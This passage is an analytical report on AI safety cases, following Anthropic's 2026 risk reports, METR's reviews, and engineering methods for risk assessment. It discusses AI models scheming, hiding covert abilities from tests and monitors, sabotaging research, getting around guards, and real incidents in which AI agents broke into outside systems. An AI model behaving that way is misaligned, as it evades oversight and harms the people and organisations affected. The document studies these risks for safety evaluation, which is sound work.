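Anthropic did not attach probabilities to these words, though it gave a rough size for the harm. Its priority was sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. If a reader puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 2%, a 50% increase would raise it to 3%. If "very low" means a 1 in 100 chance of that sabotage, the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. If it means 1 in 10,000, the model adds one in a million. Both readings are reasonable, and "very unlikely" in NASA's hazard tables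 was ambiguous in the same way.

Anthropic also distinguishes between marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Readers need the absolute rating too, because a competitor's release of a more dangerous model can by itself lower the marginal one.

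The evidence on automated research was thin. Part of it was a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) found several faults in it:

- The sample was too small.
- The answer options were too coarse.
- The framing of the questions was poor.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR therefore thought the survey results were of little use for judging the overall risk. The miscounted answer matters more in a survey this small than it would in a large one.

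Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. METR's other objection was that AI could speed up research a great deal before it reached that point. This was an undercutting defeater for the rating, since Anthropic's evidence could be entirely correct without ruling out that danger.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. But by May it also had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence when many outsiders use a model, because some of them would have reason to announce such a result. It would be much weaker evidence if only Anthropic's staff could use the model.

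So the February rating was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown that it was right.

METR reviewed both the original section and a version with the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommended that people read the review of the original. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the first version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Keeping both reviews is a good habit because readers can see both what Anthropic first claimed and the corrected argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also tries to mark every conclusion that depends on evidence the public cannot see.

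### The August 2026 method

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report described the risk as of 15 July. By then the company had a more capable model, which it called Model 2 and used only internally.

The section on misalignment was much more formal than before. The post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the sections on automated research and weapons were less formal. Anthropic again listed eight pathways to catastrophe, which include poor work on safety research, poisoned training data, a model copying itself out of the company, and a model tampering with government decisions.

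The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic defines the risk as the total harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done what they can. It divides misalignment into three kinds:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it affects the model across a wide range of situations
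- unknown misalignment that depends on context, appearing in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss

The total risk is the sum of three products, one for each kind:

chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic did not put numbers into this formula. It defended eight claims instead, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August words as follows:

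| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert abilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment exists unnoticed | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that depends on context | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
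| 6 | Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats is good enough | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately built in | Low |

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true but calls it an accounting identity and doubts that it is useful, since nobody can measure its terms. The formula does help people find where they disagree. Mowshowitz, for instance, accepts Claim 3 but rejects Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment existed and Anthropic had missed it, the company would be badly wrong about its own models, and its safeguards would probably be worse than it thinks. The last factor in each product has to be estimated for that situation, but it is easy to base the estimate on how well the safeguards seem to work today.

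Claim 1 supports most of the others. Covert abilities would let a model reason or act without leaving signs that people or monitoring software would notice. If the models had them, good results in alignment tests would be weaker evidence of alignment, and monitoring would catch less. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would then fail too.

This is the common-cause problem from reactor safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without covert abilities has a 1% chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would fail to stop 20% of the resulting harm. The product is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. For a model with covert abilities, suppose that the figures are 20% and 90%, or 0.18. If reviewers are 95% sure of Claim 1, the combined figure is

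0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.0109

This is more than five times the figure for a model without covert abilities, and over four-fifths of it comes from the 5% doubt. Collecting more evidence for Claim 1 would therefore strengthen this safety argument more than refining any of the later claims. Claim 1 is also the hardest to settle by testing, because a model good at hiding its abilities might hide them from the tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report.

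Claim 7 has the difficulty that Rushby's critics raised about unknown hazards. Mowshowitz argues that the eight pathways would be reassuring only as a sample of threats that Anthropic had not specifically prepared for. Answers to eight listed threats are little evidence about a ninth. Anthropic also left honest mistakes and careless work out of this section, which Mowshowitz considers a serious omission because much of the damage leading up to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what OpenAI's agents were trying to do.

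The report includes Claude's review of the argument. The review raises one of Mowshowitz's worries, that training may have shaped the models to do well on the measures used to judge them. A model's criticism can be useful here, but its approval would be weak evidence, since the question is whether models like it are trustworthy.

### Why the misalignment rating rose to "low"

Anthropic concluded that its claims still supported a rating of "very low" but raised it to "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

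Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude broke into real systems belonging to other organisations during tests of its hacking ability. The outside partner that built the tests had told Claude it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts.

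How much these incidents reveal about Claude's goals is debatable. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

The incidents do more damage to another part of Anthropic's case, the assumption that somebody at the company would notice if its models were regularly doing something seriously wrong. Nobody noticed these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a search of old records. This failure to notice is an undercutting defeater for every claim that relies on Anthropic's monitoring, whatever Claude's motives were.

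Raising the rating was therefore reasonable. Assessors of nuclear software had already worked out that a small doubt about an argument can outweigh the small probability the argument supports. But Anthropic gives no derivation for the step from "very low" to "low", so critics can't check whether one step was enough. Mowshowitz agrees with "low" and points out that Claim 8 already requires it, because a total cannot be lower than one of its parts.

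In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The January incident happened before Anthropic published its February report, whose sabotage rating was mainly about Opus 4.6. That rating was written without knowledge of the incident. Anthropic found the incident itself, but it did so because METR was going to look.

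### Eleven months without filters

The August report also corrected earlier information about Anthropic's classifiers, automatic filters meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic runs these filters on its more capable models and first released a model with them in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026, which left about 133 million exchanges unfiltered.

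The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of weapon "very low but not negligible". The February report had listed real-time filters first among the protections for the company's more capable models and described paying outsiders to look for ways past them. Such a programme can show how strong a filter is, but it gives no evidence that the filter is switched on everywhere. The Nimrod safety case similarly credited the aircraft with fire suppression in a place that had none.

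After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its February rating and also considered the current one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and notes that the rating did not go above "low".

The number of exchanges shows how large the gap was but not how much harm it caused. Most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with weapons, and contractors should be easier to trace than anonymous members of the public. A modest correction may well be right, but nobody outside Anthropic could have made it. METR's published reviews of the February documents covered sabotage and automated research, and the weapons section described the filter well but gave no indication that it was off.

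Correcting an old rating takes some honesty, because the company could have fixed the filters and just published a new rating. The correction also lets people count how often Anthropic's ratings turn out to be too low, which is the only way to find out whether the ratings are well calibrated. For two of February's four ratings, facts have already emerged that predate publication but that Anthropic did not know at the time. In both cases they made the risk look worse, as one would expect if the company's records are incomplete.

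### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic and METR disagreed most about the risk from automated research. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk "low" but was less confident than before, partly because its best tests had saturated, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to reveal further progress.

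The company's threshold was twice the pace of progress before AI began to help. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

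In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, because the public wording was consistent with the estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold.

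On the same day, METR published a much larger study of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They compared the current pace of model improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

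| Basis of the estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Test scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models are.

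METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made it 1.8 times the earlier rate, just under the threshold. But if AI was already helping before October 2025, comparing the current pace with the pace without any AI would give a higher figure. Nobody can tell from such evidence whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, so little should depend on the difference.

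Anthropic's policy avoids part of this difficulty because the threshold applies if the company either observes such acceleration or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

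The statement is consistent with METR's estimate, but Anthropic does not concede in it that July's models had crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work may have played a part, though Anthropic also had three more months of its own data. In May METR had criticised the company for overlooking acceleration short of full automation, and six months later that kind of acceleration was the reason for crossing a threshold.

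A threshold is useful only if the developer doesn't move it when a model gets close. Between the February and August reports, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz finds the new wording on research acceptable, but he expects developers in general to reword a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to keep to the original threshold even then, because a developer in a hurry to release a model can easily persuade itself that a crossing doesn't count.

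### Redaction, vetoes and METR's independence

The terms on which METR worked changed during 2026:

| Subject of METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| The model Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's test scores and answers, one interview, and a few tests of METR's own | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment (October) | The internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact it |
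| Automated research (November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information |

The summary on Mythos 5.1 was the least independent of these. METR (2026) drafted it, Anthropic edited it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic to publish.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) questioned the August method in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but agreed that the risk was low. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can make people write more cautiously even if it is never used.

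By then Anthropic had announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising METR access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the arrangement covered six METR evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

Anthropic kept the right to redact, however, and used it on the November study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

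The explanation is plausible, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material needed protecting for safety. The loss is serious because, as METR notes, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This is the material critics could have helped with most. When LeMessurier withheld his wind data, engineers took forty years to test his claim about Citicorp Center properly.

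METR's right to disclose redactions makes up for some of this, because readers know when a conclusion depends on hidden evidence and can trust it less.

The other dispute is about METR itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

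METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude for the November study. The consultancy Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, because Anthropic is paying it to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

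METR's record is mixed evidence on whether its ties have influenced it. It has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including that the February rating lacked support and that the August report may have missed a crossed threshold. It also read the material closely enough to notice one miscounted survey answer, whereas the Nimrod's independent adviser approved work without reading it. But METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in October 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026. The ratings may have been right each time, though reviewers reluctant to upset friends would probably also have criticized the reasoning sharply and agreed with the result.

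Gyges's argument is strongest on authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisor away, and a British nuclear operator can't start a reactor until the regulator agrees. METR can only publish its findings, and only while Anthropic gives it access.

METR's reviews also arrive late. It published its November verdict on July's models sixteen weeks after the date it covered, and had examined a newer model, Mythos 5.1, in the meantime. If research is moving twice as fast as before, about as much progress happens in that time as used to happen in eight months. Evaluators who already work inside the company could shorten the delay, which may be the most practical benefit of the new access.

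## Whether the engineering conventions fit AI systems

Anthropic now publishes arguments for its models' safety, but it has adopted few of the methods engineers use to build such arguments. Some safety engineers want AI developers to adopt far more of them. Sceptics doubt that methods made for reactors and aircraft can work for AI systems, which have no long record of failures, change every few months, lack a clear specification and may recognise when people are testing them.

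### Evidence from development as well as testing

Much of the recent work on AI safety cases builds on *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024). It lists sixteen arguments that a developer could combine, and rates each for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

Feakins and colleagues complain that work on AI safety cases has kept the name but dropped much of the engineering practice. Developers usually argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it before release and found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but their case rests largely on decisions they made throughout the design. Supporters of AI safety cases often cite the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, but that experience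 is no reason to expect the same benefit if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries relied on.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the response to each. Developers should remove a hazard if they can, reduce it if they can't, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. For example, a model learns about biological weapons from its training text, and there is too much text to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds another safeguard for requests that still get through. Somebody must then accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

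Records of development would be especially useful if models can recognise tests, because behaving well during a test doesn't change what a model was trained on. The evidence is still weaker than in aviation, because nobody knows how a change in training affects a model's goals as precisely as engineers know how a thicker blade affects an engine. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may not carry over to AI, and that mathematical proof will be difficult for large neural networks.

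They are less convincing on extreme harms. They notice that a tiny chance of human extinction could make the assessed risk infinite, and suggest the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. This rule lets an owner stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so someone still has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable.

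### The system around the model

At the University of York, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a safety case for the whole system in which a model works. It links four arguments:

- The people affected have had their interests weighed, including trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy.
- The complete system is safe, with its equipment, monitoring and human supervisors.
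- Any model trained for one task is safe for that task.
- Any general-purpose model has adequate safeguards against its dangerous abilities.

One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors identify the danger of giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers then penalise the model in training for recommending the drug in such cases. The safety case has to connect the medical claim to the technical one.

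Limiting a safety case to one use of a model removes much of the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour. A hospital can say what a model that advises on sepsis must not do, even though nobody can specify correct behaviour for a model that people might use for anything. Rapid change remains a problem, because the hospital would have to revisit its safety argument each time the supplier updated the model.

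Habli and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own, because someone with bad intentions and other resources has to use it. That was easier to accept in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in supports their larger argument for a system-wide approach. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so the failure lay partly in the surrounding system, which a test of the model alone would not have covered. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also argues for a system-wide approach, drawing mainly on Nancy Leveson's work.

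Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They compare AI assurance with how engineers develop a system such as an autopilot. The engineers describe the system's surroundings and what it must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, verify it against the requirements, and assemble the safety case.

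Machine learning makes specification and verification hard because nobody understands in detail how the resulting system works. A general-purpose model makes the earlier steps hard too, since its developer doesn't know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft failures to a flaw in those earlier steps, poor checking of the safety requirements, and none to poor verification that a system met them. They suggest that AI developers work through representative uses in detail, including everyday ones, because a minor harm can become intolerable when a popular model repeats it on a vast scale.

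They think that testing a model from the outside gives "very low confidence", and that adjusting the model to make it safer "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They would add a guard, a simpler, separate program that checks what the main system does. A guard on a reactor needs only a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, not a detailed model of the core.

A guard can work even if the AI behaves differently in use than in tests, and engineers may be able to keep it when they replace the AI. It works best where checking the AI's work is much easier than doing it. A guard could keep an AI from raising the pressure in a chemical plant too far, but no short list of measurements can show that thousands of lines of AI-written code are free of sabotage. A more capable model might also find a way around a guard that stopped its predecessor.

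### Risk assessment with broad bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to do for AI what the Reactor Safety Study did for reactors. They acknowledge that neural networks don't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, as a power grid does, and that an AI system can find ways to fail that its designers never listed. Their method therefore asks for rough estimates and written reasons:

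1. Choose one aspect of the system, such as an ability, an area of knowledge, its access to tools, or a part of society it could affect.
2. Imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm could follow. The system might do something dangerous well or something useful badly.
3. Trace the chain of events from the system to the harm.
4. Rate the severity from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic), considering deaths, economic damage and other effects.
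5. Rate the likelihood over a set period from 8 (odds between 1:1 and 1:10) down to 0 (odds longer than one to a trillion).
6. Look up the two ratings in a table, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9.

To estimate a likelihood, assessors multiply the probabilities along the chain, each one conditional on the steps before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of possessing a dangerous skill. If it does, there is a 2% chance that someone misuses it within a year, and a 1% chance that the misuse causes serious harm. The result is

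0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 per year.

If another assessor puts the chance of misuse at 20%, the answer rises to 1 in 1,000. The two assessors then compare their reasons. If both estimates still look well justified, the team keeps the higher one.

The bands are a sensible response to the lack of a failure record, because assessors don't have to defend choosing 2% over 3%, but they don't replace that record. If a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) gets past a filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that as evidence for one step. They have no comparable evidence for how society would react to a new kind of attack. The first version of the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues left the consistency of assessments to later studies.

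Another weakness of the summary score is that it reflects only the highest risk level that any single scenario reaches, whereas reactor analysts add up the frequencies of all their accident sequences. A hundred separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, would together come to about 1 in 100, but the summary score would be the same as for one of them. The Reactor Safety Study found that many common, undramatic faults contributed most of the risk, and a maximum can hide risk of this kind. The tool prints the number of scenarios at each level, but readers can't simply add these numbers up because the tool's categories overlap.

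Comparing risks is sometimes easier than estimating an absolute risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments, which are meant to show that a system is no worse than some baseline. A company could compare a coding assistant's mistakes with those of its programmers, but it has no such baseline for an AI system that tries to escape human control.

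### A reliability engineer's view

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* examines AI from the perspective of refinery safety. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. The highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Before the first atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% to 10% for human extinction from AI.

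Five per cent is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer admits that the comparison is crude, because the survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project or one year, and it ignores AI's benefits. The figure also summarises opinions, so it could be badly wrong. But even if it is 100 times too high, the risk is still more than 100 times Compton's limit.

The engineer thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. The conventions are still relevant, because mature industries don't start a hazardous operation until they can show that it is safe enough, and by that rule the lack of a failure record is a reason to wait.

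The review also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. Developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may only teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. This possibility is the hardest feature of AI for engineering methods to deal with. An engineer can find a stuck valve by trying to close it, because a valve doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, as a deceptive model might.

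The engineer knew of no leading developer that had published a concrete estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic has since given ratings in words, but these only partly fill that gap.

### Greenblatt's estimate of what high assurance would take

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases in time. He meant cases showing that a company's AI would add less than 0.25% to the risk of existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that companies would have such a case at under 20% if someone built an AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at virtually every mental task.

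One obstacle is security, because the company would probably have to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model. The other is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out good enough to bring his own probability of scheming down to about 3%. The company would then need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1, meaning evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the AI is safe as if it isn't. A probability of 3% is the same as odds of 3 to 97, so

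(3/97) / 13 ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24%.

Safeguards that work even against a scheming model could provide some of this reduction. Greenblatt gave a 40% chance that they could not reduce the risk tenfold at a bearable cost. Even a tenfold reduction would leave the risk at about 0.3%, slightly above his limit.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to yield large likelihood ratios if models recognise them. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a scheming model, which usually recognises the test, passes 80% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.2. More tests of the same kind would add little, because a model that recognises one would probably recognise the others.

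The figure of 13 depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone four times as optimistic, starting from 0.75%, would need a ratio of only about 3. Greenblatt expects that even researchers this optimistic couldn't confidently rule out scheming. He may be right, but without a record of failures, nobody can easily settle which starting point is better.

On fairly optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that earlier AI systems could add about six years' worth of safety research. But about five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster, and the company would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

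These are reasons to expect AI developers to fall short of a strict standard, but they don't show that the standard is wrong. A failed safety case still serves part of its purpose if it stops a dangerous system. Greenblatt doubts that it would, because a long pause would ruin a company's position against its competitors. He also thinks the more responsible companies often shouldn't pause, since they could use their AI to reduce the danger from less careful ones. A regulator with power over all the companies would weaken both arguments, but he thinks strong government action is unlikely in so short a time.

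### Whether arguing for safety distorts research

Greenblatt also worries that writing safety cases makes researchers worse at judging risk, because they have to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they collect evidence, especially evidence of danger that other people could recognise. He sees little use in a test that could strengthen a safety case if the model passed but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it failed.

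Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies mainly to AI safety cases. This answers the criticism only in part, because the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience, and its writers still started from the belief that the aircraft was safe.

Clymer's experience has been the opposite of what Greenblatt fears. Thinking about safety cases made him notice problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, such as a model that turns hostile once and then persuades its other copies to do the same. Both Greenblatt's concern and Clymer's experience are plausible. A researcher who is free to conclude that the case fails will probably learn more from writing it than one whose employer has already set a release date.

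Wisakanto and colleagues are also concerned that people who want a manageable argument may define the system's use too narrowly and leave out awkward risks. The York approach makes such risks harder to leave out because it includes the system's surroundings, but someone still has to decide where those surroundings end.

### Public evidence before standards

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. The field probably needs shared technical standards, but people can't write them until they know what each company is doing and how well it works. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence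 behind these claims.

Publication would let competitors copy methods that work, since legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately. It would also bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development. Readers could judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. METR explained its methods in an appendix to its report on the break-in, but left out the prompts and code.

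The history of engineering mostly supports Cotra. American structural engineers could calibrate their load factors because they had statistics on loads and materials, and other people could object before the committee adopted the result. But the published details of an AI test can end up in the training text of later models and help those models recognise the test, a problem that hardly arises with steel beams. AI also changes quickly, so evidence about one model may be out of date before anyone agrees on a standard. That favours standards for how to produce and report evidence over fixed pass marks on particular tests.

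### Current laws and company commitments

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its third draft included duties to analyse systemic risks, decide whether they were acceptable, and write a safety and security report on each model, according to Wisakanto and colleagues. Under the final version, published in July 2025, developers are also asked to state foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which are conditions of rebuttal in Toulmin's terms.

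California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. TensorFeed reports that it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check, but it will indicate danger less reliably as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

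In May, OpenAI (2026) published its own framework for both California's law and the European code. The framework applies to released models and, OpenAI says, in some cases to internal models that might get around human oversight. Neither set of rules makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its safety argument, as a British nuclear operator must.

OpenAI has since promised more than these rules require. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that new abilities make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety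 cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This partly meets Feakins and colleagues' call for evidence from development.

The November post also makes a claim of the precise kind that Cotra finds lacking, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outsider with access could test this claim. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to work inside the company, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

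OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety rules and four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Without such laws, the company can still accept its own weak safety case or drop the requirement.
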